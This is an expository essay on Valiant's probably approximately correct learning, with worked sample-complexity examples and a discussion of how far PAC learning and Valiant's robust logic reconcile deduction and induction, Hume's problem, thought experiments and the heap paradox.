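# Valiant's Probably Approximately Correct Learning and the Reconciliation of Deduction and Induction

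## Deduction, induction and the definition of PAC learning

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical definition of what it takes to learn a general rule from examples. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984) gave the original version in *A Theory of the Learnable*. Roughly, a learner meets the definition if, with a feasible amount of computation, it very likely finds a rule that is correct for nearly all the cases it later encounters. The study of what is learnable in this sense grew into computational learning theory, a branch of computer science, and Valiant received the 2010 Turing Award partly for starting it.

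Philosophers have long distinguished deductive reasoning, which gives certainty, as in mathematical proofs, from inductive reasoning, which draws on experience and does not give certainty. In PAC learning, the learner reasons inductively, from cases it has seen to cases it has not, while a mathematical proof limits how often and how badly the learner goes wrong. Valiant later built a logic in which rules learned this way serve as premises for further reasoning. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how far this work brings deduction and induction together.

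### Hume's problem

In a deductive inference, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example that all human beings are mortal and Madonna is a human being, so Madonna is mortal. Accepting both premises and denying the conclusion would be a contradiction. According to the article, the conclusion contains no information that was not already in the premises, at least implicitly. Deduction also does not guarantee that the premises are true. If some human beings turned out to be immortal, the inference about Madonna would still be valid, but its conclusion might be false.

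An inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and true premises do not guarantee a true conclusion. In the standard example, every loaf of bread of a certain look that a man has eaten has nourished him, so he concludes that the next such loaf will too. Science and daily life both need such inferences because their conclusions go beyond the premises. But the man's conclusion could still be false, since the next loaf may be poisoned.

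The bread example comes from David Hume's *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume accepted that people draw conclusions about the next loaf from the loaves they have already eaten, and that only a fool would stop doing so. He asked what argument supports this step, and he allowed for only two kinds. A demonstrative argument, as in mathematics, shows that the opposite of its conclusion is contradictory. But there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes its course, so that something falls from the clouds looking exactly like snow and tastes of salt. An argument from experience might be that inferences of this sort have served people well so far. But every argument from experience depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which is the point in need of support, so the argument is circular. The philosopher Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*,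 calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle. On her reconstruction, neither kind of argument can establish it, and there is no third kind. Hume thought people keep making these inferences out of habit.

### What the definition requires

PAC learning deals with a tidier situation than Hume's eater of bread, and much of the definition consists in saying exactly how tidy. Take a learner, human or machine, that has to tell mammals from other animals. Each case is an animal, described by features such as whether it has hair and whether it lays eggs. An example is a case together with its correct label, yes or no. Some rule fixes the labels. This is the target concept, and the learner does not know it. What the learner does have is a hypothesis class, the set of rules from which it may choose its answer. In the basic version of the definition the target belongs to the class, so at least one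 available rule fits every example perfectly. (When nobody can promise that much, theorists speak of agnostic learning, and ask only that the learner do nearly as well as the best rule in the class.)

Some cases occur often, such as sparrows, and others rarely, such as echidnas. Their frequencies make up a probability distribution, D. The i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption is that every example, past or future, is drawn independently from the same D. The distribution can have any shape, and the learner need not know it, but it must not change over time. *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, an early survey by Kearns, Li, Valiant and colleagues, states that this is the only assumption it makes about D.

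D also determines how success is measured. The error of a rule is the probability that the rule and the target disagree about a fresh case from D, so a mistake about an animal adds to the error in proportion to how often that animal turns up. Kearns and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has to recognise lions. In the whole animal kingdom, it may need a rule like "a large mammal with claws and four legs". If all its animals come from a circus, during training and afterwards, "has claws" may be accurate enough, even though it is a poor description of a lion.

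Two numbers between 0 and 1 then set the standard. The first, ε, is the largest error a rule may have and still pass as approximately correct. The second, δ, is the largest probability with which the learner may fail to find such a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, call a hypothesis class H PAC learnable if there is an algorithm, and for each ε and δ a number of examples m(ε, δ), such that for every distribution D and every target in H

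Pr[ error(h) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where h is the rule that the algorithm outputs after m(ε, δ) or more examples, and the probability is over the random draw of those examples. The smallest m that will do is the sample complexity of the class. The order of the clauses matters a good deal here. One number m has to serve for all distributions and all targets in the class, so the learner can work out how many examples to collect before it has seen any. (Valiant originally made a single parameter do the work of both ε and δ.)

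The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who reviewed Valiant's book *Probably Approximately Correct* for SIAM News (2013), uses the platypus to explain why the definition has two tolerances. Platypuses and echidnas are mammals that lay eggs. A learner whose sample contains neither may conclude that mammals are warm-blooded, have hair, suckle their young and bear them live. This rule is approximately correct because it is wrong only about platypuses and echidnas, which are rare. The tolerance ε allows for such errors, since a finite sample will usually miss some rare cases.

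Requiring a learner to always be approximately correct makes no allowance for an unrepresentative sample. A random sample of mammals has a tiny chance of containing only platypuses and echidnas, and a sensible learner may then conclude that all mammals lay eggs, which is false of almost every mammal. No algorithm can eliminate this risk, but more examples reduce it, and δ sets the upper limit on how large it can be.

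Davis's review in SIAM News gives an example that shows why the definition requires no knowledge of D. Suppose 99.9% of the mammals drawn from D are platypuses and echidnas. The learner will then probably arrive at the egg-laying rule. That rule is approximately correct under D, because its error is measured under the same D that generated the sample.

The last part of the definition concerns running time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of its steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³, where n might be the number of features. For 100 features, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Computer scientists treat a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time. A PAC learner is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ, so that greater accuracy or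 confidence never requires exponentially more time. By this standard alone, an algorithm could qualify by storing its examples and postponing all the work until it is asked about a new case. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David therefore require that the finished rule be quick to apply as well.

Authors differ on whether the definition of "learnable" should require efficiency. Valiant includes this requirement, as do Kearns and colleagues. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David first define learnability without limiting computation and discuss running time some chapters later. Below, "PAC learnable" implies no limit on running time, and "efficiently PAC learnable" means that running time is limited too.

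### A worked case: conjunctions over twenty features

Suppose each case has 20 yes/no features and the target is a conjunction, a rule that joins conditions with "and". Each condition is a literal, meaning a feature or its negation, such as "has a mane" or "has no mane". Twenty features give 40 literals, and the learner is not told which of them the target contains.

The algorithm starts with all 40 at once. No case can satisfy this opening rule, since it demands that every feature be both present and absent. The algorithm then goes through the examples, ignores the negative ones, and at each positive one strikes out every literal that the example contradicts. If a lion in the sample has no mane, "has a mane" goes. If a later lion has one, "has no mane" goes too, and from then on manes play no part in the rule. The first positive example always removes exactly 20 literals, one per feature.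 Later ones remove fewer, and most of them soon remove none. (The method is a special case of the first algorithm in Valiant's 1984 paper.)

The algorithm never removes a literal that belongs to the target, because every positive example satisfies the whole target. The current rule therefore always consists of the target's literals and perhaps some surplus ones, which can only make it too strict. It may reject a real lion, but it never accepts anything the target rejects. The algorithm can ignore the negative examples because its final rule will classify them correctly anyway. Since the algorithm has removed every literal that a positive example contradicts, the final rule also classifies the positive examples correctly and so fits the entire sample.

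A rule can fit the sample and still have a large error, so the remaining step is to show that this is very unlikely. A rule is bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad rule misclassifies a random example with probability greater than ε, so it classifies the example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. Because the examples are independent, it classifies all m of them correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

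That holds for one bad rule, picked in advance. The learner picks its rule only after seeing the sample, and might hit on whichever bad rule got lucky, so what matters is the chance that *any* bad rule survives. This is at most the sum of the separate chances, and the class contains at most |H| bad rules:

Pr[ some bad rule fits all m examples ] ≤ |H| · e^(−εm).

The learner wants the right-hand side to be no greater than δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

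m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The argument uses no property specific to conjunctions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state the bound for every finite class that contains the target and for any algorithm whose output fits the sample.

The bound also requires |H|, the number of conjunctions. Each of the 20 features can appear plain, appear negated or be absent, which makes 3²⁰ combinations, and one more rule gives "no" for every case. So |H| is 3,486,784,402, and its natural logarithm is about 21.97. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.61, and the bound is (21.97 + 4.61)/0.05, or about 531.6, so 532 examples are enough. For any target conjunction and any distribution, the algorithm has at least a 99% chance of producing a rule that is wrong on no more than 5% of cases drawn from that distribution. The 532 examples include at most about 0.05% of the 1,048,576 different cases that 20 features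 allow.

Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million only raises the number of examples needed, m, from 532 to 716. Improving accuracy has a larger effect, since halving ε doubles m to 1,064. Going from 20 features to 40 roughly squares the number of possible rules but only raises m from 532 to 971, because m depends on the logarithm of the class's size. The bound becomes useless if the class is unrestricted. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to label the million-odd cases, and a learner that had to consider all of them would need, by this formula, some 14.5 million examples, far more than there are cases. The figure of 532 depends on knowing beforehand that the target is a conjunction.

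### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

If the features are measurements, such as height and weight, the class usually contains infinitely many rules, so ln|H| is useless. It is replaced by the VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of intervals contains the rules that answer yes inside some interval on a line and no outside it. Given two points, there is an interval that contains both, one that contains neither, and one for each point alone. Given three, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2. It is 4 for upright rectangles in the plane and 20 for conjunctions over 20 features.

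A class with infinite VC dimension cannot be learned for every distribution. For any m, such a class can label some set of 2m cases in every possible way. A learner that has seen the labels of m of them has no information about the other m, because every labelling of those is still possible. If D spreads its probability evenly over the 2m cases, the learner can do no better than guess on the half it has not seen. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved the converse, under mild technical conditions, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). If computing time is ignored, a class is therefore learnable for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to that dimension. The number of adjustable parameters in a rule is a poor substitute for VC dimension. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe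 a class of sine-wave rules with a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

The general bound is a loose estimate of how many examples a given learner will need. Blumer and colleagues illustrate this with the concept of a man of "medium build", which they define as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". These ranges form a rectangle, and their learner outputs the smallest rectangle that encloses all the positive examples. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the general formula with a VC dimension of 4 gives 5,135 examples, but a direct analysis of this learner shows that 480 are enough.

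### How many examples, and how much computing

The bounds so far tell us how many examples it takes before a rule that fits the sample is probably a good one. They don't tell us how to find a rule that fits. For conjunctions, this is easy. Striking out literals over 532 examples and 20 features takes about 10,600 checks. Trying all 3.5 billion conjunctions against the same sample might take nearly two trillion checks, and each additional feature would triple the number of conjunctions.

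For other classes, a small number of examples is enough, but searching for a rule that fits them is infeasible. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all rules that a C++ program of at most 1,000 bits can compute. There are about 2^1000 such programs, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693. If one of the programs is the target, about 14,000 examples suffice for the same ε and δ as before. But the obvious way to find a program that fits those examples is to try the programs one by one, and 2^1000 is far greater than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

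Learning can also be difficult for a much smaller class, the rules that join three conjunctions with "or". There are at most 3⁶⁰ of these over 20 features, so 1,411 examples are enough. Yet no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such rules and state its answer in the same form unless RP = NP, which would mean that a large family of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable has fast randomised solutions. The proof shows how a fast learner could be used to decide quickly whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, which is one of the problems in that family.

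The obstacle disappears if the learner may express its hypothesis in a different form. Any "or" of three conjunctions is equivalent to a single conjunction in which each condition is an "or" of three literals. So the learner can treat every triple of literals as a new feature, 64,000 of them when n is 20, and strike out triples as it struck out single literals before. This takes polynomial time, but the hypothesis class is now much larger, so the bound on the number of examples grows with n³ instead of n.

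Even conjunctions become hard to learn in the agnostic setting, where the target may lie outside the class. The number of examples needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which is tolerable. But finding the conjunction that makes the fewest mistakes on a given sample is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the number of features and examples.

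## Valiant's claim that learning can be a kind of deduction

Going from a sample of lions to a rule about all lions looks like induction, but Valiant called it deduction in the 1984 paper that introduced the definition. This is partly a matter of wording. He was interested in skills such as recognising a table, which people have without being able to state the algorithm they use. He counted a skill as learned if the learner acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. A learner who isn't given the program must work it out, and in much of the paper "deduce" means little more than "work out".

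Valiant also made a more substantial claim, that his learners would have enough information for a reliable deduction. In more traditional approaches, he wrote, learning means "inducing" a rule (the quotation marks are his) from information too limited for such a deduction. He referred readers to a companion paper, *Deductive Learning*, for more on this problem.

The problem arises even with a single conjunction. Suppose there are 20 features, the target concept is "is large", and someone else chooses which positive examples the learner sees. Half of the 524,288 possible large cases have claws. The learner could see all 262,144 of those and still be unable to tell "is large" from "is large and has claws". Random examples mostly remove the difficulty, provided that later cases come from the same distribution. If large animals without claws are common, one will soon appear in the sample and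 rule out "is large and has claws". If they are rare, it hardly matters which rule the learner adopts.

### What the learner may ask for

Valiant defines a learning machine as a "learning protocol" together with a "deduction procedure". The protocol specifies what information the learner can get from outside, and the deduction procedure turns that information into a program for recognising the concept. His basic protocol has two routines. EXAMPLES takes no input and returns a random positive example. ORACLE takes a case the learner made up and returns 1 if it is a positive example and 0 otherwise. Valiant suggested that the oracle in a real system might be a human expert or a database of past observations.

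Valiant settled on this protocol by asking what would make a teacher too powerful or too weak. A teacher who can choose the order of the examples, and repeat them, can encode the whole program in binary using only two different cases, which amounts to programming the learner. Without typical examples, the learner may have no positive case to start from. If exactly one of the 1,048,576 cases over 20 features is positive, a learner with only the oracle may have to ask about nearly all of them to find it, and each further feature doubles the number of cases.

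The 1984 definition differs from the later one in some details. It requires that the learned rule never accept a case that the target rejects, though the rule may reject a small fraction of the positive cases. Valiant mentioned a version that allows errors of both kinds, but his results did not need it. His examples may also leave some features undetermined, and such a description counts as positive only if every way of filling in those features gives a positive case. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, reports that a richer theory has since developed for complete descriptions.

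### Marbles in an urn

Valiant's explanation of how a random sample can be enough rests on a lemma, which he illustrates with an urn. The urn contains a very large number of marbles of S different kinds, in unknown proportions. The lemma gives a number of draws after which the kinds not yet drawn very probably make up only a tiny fraction of the marbles.

Let L(h, S) be the smallest number of independent trials for which the following holds: if each trial has a chance of at least 1/h of success, the chance of fewer than S successes is below 1/h. The letter h stands here for a number greater than 1, not for a rule, and it sets accuracy and confidence together, so h = 100 corresponds to ε = δ = 0.01. Valiant proved that

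L(h, S) ≤ 2h(S + ln h).

For 50 kinds of marble and h = 100, this is 200 × (50 + 4.605), or about 10,921. After that many draws, there is a better than 99% chance that the kinds not yet drawn make up less than 1% of the urn.

To see why, call a draw a success if it brings up a new kind. Suppose that after 10,921 draws the missing kinds still make up at least 1% of the urn. They must have made up at least 1% all along, because their share can only fall as new kinds turn up. So every draw had at least a 1% chance of success, and on average one would expect at least 109 successes. Yet there were fewer than 50, since some kind is still missing. By the lemma, the chance of such a shortfall is less than 1%. (The bound is generous. An exact calculation for these numbers gives roughly 6,800 draws.)

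The argument works for any proportions. A very rare kind will probably be missing from the sample, but it makes up very little of the urn. The argument does require S to be limited. Valiant points out that if every marble is of a different kind, you can learn very little about the rest from a small sample.

### Learning k-CNF formulas from positive examples

The paper's first theorem applies the urn lemma to rules written as k-CNF formulas. A k-CNF formula (for "conjunctive normal form") joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins at most k literals with "or". For instance, "(has a mane or is female) and (is large or is young)" is a 2-CNF formula. A 1-CNF formula is a plain conjunction.

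This is the same algorithm that learned conjunctions over twenty features, but with clauses instead of literals. It starts with every clause of at most k literals, and it uses EXAMPLES but never ORACLE. When it sees a lion with neither a mane nor stripes, it removes the clause "has a mane or has stripes".

As before, the current rule, g, keeps all of the target's conditions, so it may be too strict but never accepts a case that the target rejects.

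We still need to limit how many positive examples g rejects. Let X be the probability that g rejects a random positive example. When g rejects one, the example has made at least one remaining clause false, and the algorithm removes at least one clause. So X is also the probability that the next example removes a clause. Removing clauses can only make g accept more examples, so X never rises.

The urn lemma now applies, with removing a clause in place of drawing a new kind of marble. Let S be the number of clauses at the start, and let the algorithm draw L(h, S) examples. If X is still at least 1/h at the end, then every example had at least a 1/h chance of removing a clause. Some clauses must also remain, since a rule with no clauses would accept everything. Fewer than S of the examples therefore removed a clause, and by the lemma the chance of this is below 1/h. So with probability greater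 than 1 − 1/h, the final rule rejects less than a fraction 1/h of the positive cases.

Valiant bounds the number of clauses by (2n)^(k+1), where n is the number of features. For a fixed k this is a polynomial, so the algorithm is efficient, but the bound on the number of examples can still be large. For 2-CNF formulas over 20 features and h = 100, the theorem gives 12.8 million examples, about twelve times the number of possible cases. Much of that comes from the rough count of clauses. There are only 800, leaving out trivial ones such as "has a mane or has no mane", and putting 800 into the urn bound gives about 161,000 examples. The bound for finite classes, which Servedio uses for the same kind of algorithm, gives about 55,900. Polynomial growth helps more on larger problems. For 100 features, even Valiant's rough count gives 1.6 billion examples, while the number of possible cases is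 about 10^30.

Servedio also reports that the running time grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k, and that no learner can do much better for k-CNF formulas, because the number of examples needed grows in the same way unless k is close to n. He adds that a faster method might exist for rules that join k conjunctions with "or", which the learner can rewrite as k-CNF formulas, but as of November 2025 nobody had found one for constant k. Valiant suspected, partly on evidence from cryptography, that the learnable classes are quite limited. If so, he wrote, a teacher can convey a complicated concept only by building it up from simpler ones, which the teacher has to identify, name and put in order.

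His other two theorems use oracles. One is about rules that join conjunctions with "or" and contain no negations. The learner starts with a rule that rejects everything. When EXAMPLES returns a case that the current rule rejects, the learner takes each feature in the case's description, asks ORACLE whether the description would still guarantee a positive case without it, and drops it if so. The remaining features form one of the target's conjunctions, which the learner adds to its rule. Each conjunction is like a kind of marble, so for a target with 50 conjunctions over 20 features, the 10,921 examples from the urn are enough, along with at most 1,000 questions. The other theorem is about formulas in which each feature appears at most once. The learner needs more powerful oracles but no examples, and it always finds exactly the right formula.

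### How much of this is deduction?

The theorem about formulas that use each feature at most once describes deduction in the ordinary sense. If the target has that form and the oracles' answers are true, the learner's conclusion must be true. The k-CNF theorem is more complicated, because the learned rule's acceptances and rejections are not equally justified.

If the target is a k-CNF formula and the positive examples really are positive, it follows deductively that every case the learned rule accepts is positive, including cases that nobody has observed. This certainty about unobserved cases depends mostly on the premise about the form of the target, which could easily be wrong. Kearns and colleagues say that single conjunctions are probably not rich enough to describe the real world. If no conjunction picks out the lions, a learner that assumes one does may accept animals that aren't lions.

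A rejection, by contrast, can be wrong even when all the premises are true. Kearns and colleagues imagine a learner whose sample happens to contain only lions that can walk on two legs. It keeps "walks on two legs" as a condition and goes on to reject most lions. This can happen through bad luck alone, even if being a lion is a conjunction of conditions, the labels are right, and the examples are independent draws from the distribution that later cases will come from. Kearns and colleagues write that there is "no ultimate defense" against this sort of error, although the learner can make it arbitrarily improbable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), makes the point for PAC learning in general: no finite number of examples is enough if the learner requires ε = 0 or δ = 0.

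Valiant proves that, for any distribution and any k-CNF target, the chance that the procedure ends with a rule that rejects a fraction 1/h or more of the positive cases is below 1/h. This is a statement about the procedure, and it follows deductively from the assumptions. But suppose the learner concludes that the particular rule it has found rejects few lions. That does not follow, even if we add the whole sample to the premises, because the sample may be one of the unlikely ones that produce a bad rule. This step is therefore inductive by the definition given at the start.

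The same goes for a prediction about the next animal, even if the rule is good. In *Leslie Valiant on Learning and Educability in Computers and People*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Valiant said that the guarantee concerns the average over many cases and is very weak for any single case. The guarantee also no longer holds if the distribution changes. Servedio's example is an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

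Still, Valiant's contrast with "inducing" has a basis, because random examples restrict the learner's choice in a way that hand-picked ones may not. In the worked case with 532 examples, many conjunctions may still fit the sample, but there is at least a 99% chance that every one of them errs on no more than 5% of cases. If so, any two of them disagree on at most 10% of cases, and choosing the wrong one does little harm.

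The distribution can also be arbitrarily complex without hindering the learner. Kearns and colleagues give an example in which few lions can walk on two legs, but almost all circus lions can, and no circus lion is wild. The learner needs no theory of how these features are connected, though the rule it is looking for has to be simple.

"Deduction" therefore suits the striking out of clauses, the rule's acceptance of examples and the theorem about the chance of error, but not the decision to trust a particular rule because of a particular sample. Valiant soon stopped insisting on the word, and his early survey with Kearns, Li and Pitt calls the field "theoretical induction". Aaronson also describes the basic theorem as identifying situations in which *induction* is guaranteed to work with high probability.

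### Natural inputs and thought experiments

Valiant ends the 1984 paper by imagining a world in which one robot has found a k-CNF formula that recognises elephants. By his theorem, this robot can teach the formula to other robots just by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. The other robots will then very probably agree with it about nearly all the elephants they are likely to meet.

That agreement covers only what Valiant calls natural inputs, the cases that occur in practice. (*Learnability*, an early exposition of his model, describes the distribution as a measure of naturalness.) Suppose one robot has seen an albino elephant and dropped "is grey" from its rule, while another has seen only grey elephants and kept it. The two robots will almost never disagree in practice. They would disagree about a pink elephant, but neither has learned anything that could settle the question. Meanings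 can also drift as robots teach one another. Each pupil's rule is at least as strict as its teacher's, so the concept can only narrow. If each of ten successive lessons excludes 1% of the elephants the rule still covered, the final rule excludes almost 10% of those covered at the start.

Valiant thought this had considerable philosophical implications. If a learnable concept is only a short program for distinguishing some natural inputs from others, then people who share a concept need not agree about unnatural inputs, and thought experiments about such inputs "may be meaningless activities".

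This goes further than the theorem, which gives no guarantee about cases outside the distribution but doesn't show that learners must go wrong or disagree there. Valiant's ORACLE answers questions about cases the learner has made up, whether or not they occur in nature, and with his more powerful oracles a learner can find a formula that is right about every possible case. So questions about invented cases can be informative if something determines the answers.

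Scientists also use thought experiments successfully. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine recounts Galileo's argument against the theory that heavy things fall faster than light ones. If a heavy object is tied to a light one and both are dropped from a tower, the theory implies that the light object should slow the heavy one down, but also that the pair should fall faster than either alone, because together they are heavier. The theory therefore contradicts itself, and showing this doesn't depend on anyone's trained ability to classify strange cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* raises the question of why philosophy should be more restrictive than science about this method. Part of an answer is that many philosophical thought experiments, unlike Galileo's, rely on judging whether a familiar word, such as "knowledge" or "person", applies to some bizarre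 case. Valiant's doubt applies most strongly to these.

Aaronson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same feature of the theory. He considers the requirement that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones the most serious drawback of the PAC model. The model fits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena unlike any yet observed. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Aaronson holds that scientists look for explanations that also cover hypothetical situations, such as the sudden disappearance of the Sun. He regards finding a mathematical model of that kind of learning as an outstanding open problem. On this view, the lack of a guarantee for unnatural inputs reflects a gap in the theory and gives no reason to think questions about them are meaningless.

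In *Probably Approximately Correct by Leslie Valiant* (2020), a review of Valiant's later book, Joshua Schrier applies the argument to the paradox of the heap, the ancient puzzle of how many grains make a heap. He answers that people have learned from piles that were either clearly heaps or clearly not, so their experience doesn't represent the piles in between. Suppose that every pile someone has seen had fewer than 20 grains or more than 10,000. The rules "at least 100 grains" and "at least 5,000 grains" then fit that experience equally well, but they give different answers for a pile of 1,000.

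This plausibly explains why people hesitate over such piles, but it is less convincing as a solution to the paradox. Piles of 1,000 grains are not exotic and are easy to make with salt. If people still disagreed about what to call them, more representative examples would not help, because there would be no fixed target concept to learn.

Schrier's diagnosis does not address the argument behind the paradox. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so the single grain left after 9,999 removals is a heap. If we assume, for simplicity, that there is a sharp boundary somewhere between one grain and 10,000, the rule about taking one grain away fails at exactly one of the 9,999 steps. It is right 99.99% of the time, which would make it approximately correct by most standards. But anyone who applies it 9,999 times in a row, using each conclusion as the next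 premise, will reach a false conclusion from a true starting point.

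## Valiant's logic for reasoning with learned rules

The heap argument fails because it repeatedly applies a rule that is only approximately correct, using each conclusion as the next premise. Yet people chain rules of thumb every day, usually without harm. In *Knowledge Infusion*, Valiant (2008) asked how a computer could do the same, and called for a framework in which it can store many uncertain pieces of knowledge and still reason from them.

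A PAC guarantee covers a rule's predictions about cases from the distribution D, but not the result when a second rule takes one of those predictions as its input. Valiant wanted a system to learn rules and reason with them logically, with a known limit on the error of the conclusion. He expected the uncertainties in the conclusions to be "at least controlled" and to shrink as the system put more effort into learning.

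### Brittle axioms and the Bayesian reply

Valiant had built the core of such a framework some years earlier. *Robust logics* (2000) starts from a dilemma about large systems programmed in mathematical logic. Logic has a clear meaning and sound proof procedures, but the systems tend to be brittle because, outside fields such as mathematics, programmers cannot in practice use every term consistently. Suppose one programmer counts stools as chairs and another writes the rule that every chair has a back. The system will prove that every stool has a back. If it also has a record of a stool without one, its knowledge is contradictory, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

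In *A Neuroidal Architecture for Cognitive Computation*, Valiant (1998) attributes the problem to what a logical rule means. In the logic that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed for artificial intelligence in 1969, "P implies Q" means that Q holds in every situation where P holds, with a situation defined as the complete state of the world. Few everyday rules are true in that sense, and P and Q themselves may have no authoritative definition.

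Bayesian models replace true and false with probabilities, but someone still has to specify which quantities matter, which of them depend on which, and how strongly. Valiant's 2008 paper therefore groups Bayesian models with classical logic as brittle in areas where nobody can supply accurate axioms. For example, a medical model that leaves out a link between two symptoms can produce a badly overconfident diagnosis even when its arithmetic is correct.

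Bayesians can reply that nobody has to write the model by hand. Markov logic, for instance, attaches a weight to each logical formula, so that a situation that violates the formula becomes less probable instead of impossible. The weights can come from data, and conflicting formulas do little harm. In *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, the computer scientist Juba (2012) presents a method that uses learned rules without ever writing them down. He grants that Markov logic and similar approaches are much more versatile than his. They model the whole distribution, so they can answer questions that his method can't. But he objects that modelling the whole distribution generally takes far more data and computing time than answering one query.

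A Bayesian model that learns from data need not be brittle, but it may require too much computation, and this seems the fairer way to put Valiant's case. In 1998 he wrote that learning appears to become less tractable when the rules have probabilistic outputs, so his rules answer only yes or no. He uses probabilities only to measure how often those answers are right.

### Scenes and rules

Valiant's system, which he calls robust logic, describes the world one scene at a time. A scene is a small collection of objects, with their properties and the relations between them. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026), which proposes adding the logic to language models, gives the example of a text in which Bob insulted Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue took revenge on Bob. The scene for this text consists of three properties, Bob(x), Joe(y) and Sue(z), and three relations,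 Insulted(x, y), Likes(z, y) and Revenges(z, x).

The letters x, y and z stand for objects in a working memory that Valiant calls the Mind's Eye. "Bob" is a property that one of the objects has. Each of the three names could apply to any of the three objects, which makes 9 possible facts, and each of the three relations could hold between any of 9 ordered pairs, which makes 27 more. A complete description of the scene consists of 36 truth values, of which the text supplies six. The rest may be false or unknown. The description grows quickly with the number of objects, and in 1998 Valiant suggested a limit of about ten objects.

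In ordinary logic, a rule about revenge might look like this:

for all x and z: [there is a y such that Insulted(x, y) & Likes(z, y)] ⇒ Revenges(z, x).

In words, if x insulted someone whom z likes, then z will take revenge on x. Robust logic replaces the arrow with an approximate equivalence, ≈, which means that the two sides nearly always have the same truth value. The equivalence is needed because a learned rule in PAC learning must classify every pair of objects as yes or no, and a wrong no counts as an error just as a wrong yes does. An implication can be true without covering every case. For example, "Whoever insults a friend of Sue's in Latin will suffer for it" may have no exceptions, but it covers almost none of the revenge in the world.

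An approximate equivalence is harder to satisfy, because its left-hand side has to cover all the common reasons for revenge. Valiant's version therefore has the broader relation "DoesBadTo" in place of "Insulted", and it adds further conditions joined by "or":

for all x and z: [there is a y such that DoesBadTo(x, y) & Likes(z, y)] or {…} or {…} ≈ Revenges(z, x).

Each condition inside the braces must also fit one of a fixed set of patterns, or schemas. Valiant gives a sample set of six. The simplest is B(x), which means that x has some property. In another, x is related to an object with some property, as when x insulted someone who is a king. The revenge condition fits the schema in which two objects are each related to a third.

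The restriction keeps the number of possible conditions manageable. If the system knows 1,000 relations, a schema with places for two of them yields about a million conditions, and one with places for three yields about a billion.

### Learning a rule and using it

To learn when revenge occurs, the system goes through every ordered pair of objects in each of its scenes. For each pair, it checks which candidate conditions hold and records whether the first object took revenge on the second. In the scene above, the pair (Sue, Bob) is a positive example, and it satisfies the condition "Bob insulted someone whom Sue likes" because Joe is such a person. If we treat the unlisted facts as false, the other eight pairs are negative examples.

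After this step, the examples have no relational structure left. Each is a row of yes/no features with a label, as in the task of telling lions from other animals, so any PAC learning algorithm can learn from them. For conditions joined by "or", the striking-out method starts with every candidate condition and removes those that hold in some negative example. If a class of functions is PAC learnable, then so are the rules built from it. Cheng (2018), in *AI Reasoning Systems*, a review of this line of work, remarks that the proof of this result "borders on tautological".

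Someone has to give the system the relations and the form of the rules beforehand, and Cheng suggests that this structure might be the hardest thing to learn.

Suppose that a new text mentions only that Bob insulted Joe and that Sue likes Joe. The left-hand side of the rule is true of Sue and Bob, so the system writes Revenges(z, x) into the scene. Suppose it has also learned that people avoid those who have taken revenge on them. The left-hand side of that rule is now true as well, so the system adds that Bob avoids Sue. It needs the text and both rules to reach this conclusion.

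The general procedure, as Cheng describes it, applies all the rules in this way repeatedly until nothing changes. If two rules give contradictory answers about a fact, the system marks the fact as undecided and continues, so a contradiction about whether the stool has a back has only a limited effect. If there is a fixed limit on how many objects a relation can connect, the procedure runs in polynomial time and finds every conclusion that a legitimate sequence of steps could reach.

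### PAC semantics and the addition of errors

Learned rules are not true in every scene, so they are not valid in the logician's sense. PAC semantics is a weaker standard that they can meet. In Juba's formulation, a statement φ is (1 − ε)-valid under a distribution D if

Pr[ φ is true in a random scene from D ] ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.1, the statement has to be true in at least 90% of scenes, not for 90% of the objects in them. *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (2026) gives the example "all squirrels are grey", which is 0.9-valid if at least 90% of scenes contain no squirrel of another colour. Even if 99% of squirrels are grey, the statement is true in only about 37% of scenes when every scene contains 100 squirrels whose colours are independent.

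Two rules that are each true in at least 90% of scenes illustrate the main result about chaining. A conclusion deduced from them must be true in any scene where both rules are true, so it can be false only where at least one rule fails. Each rule fails in at most 10% of scenes, so the scenes where at least one fails make up at most 20% of the total. The conclusion is therefore true in at least 80% of scenes.

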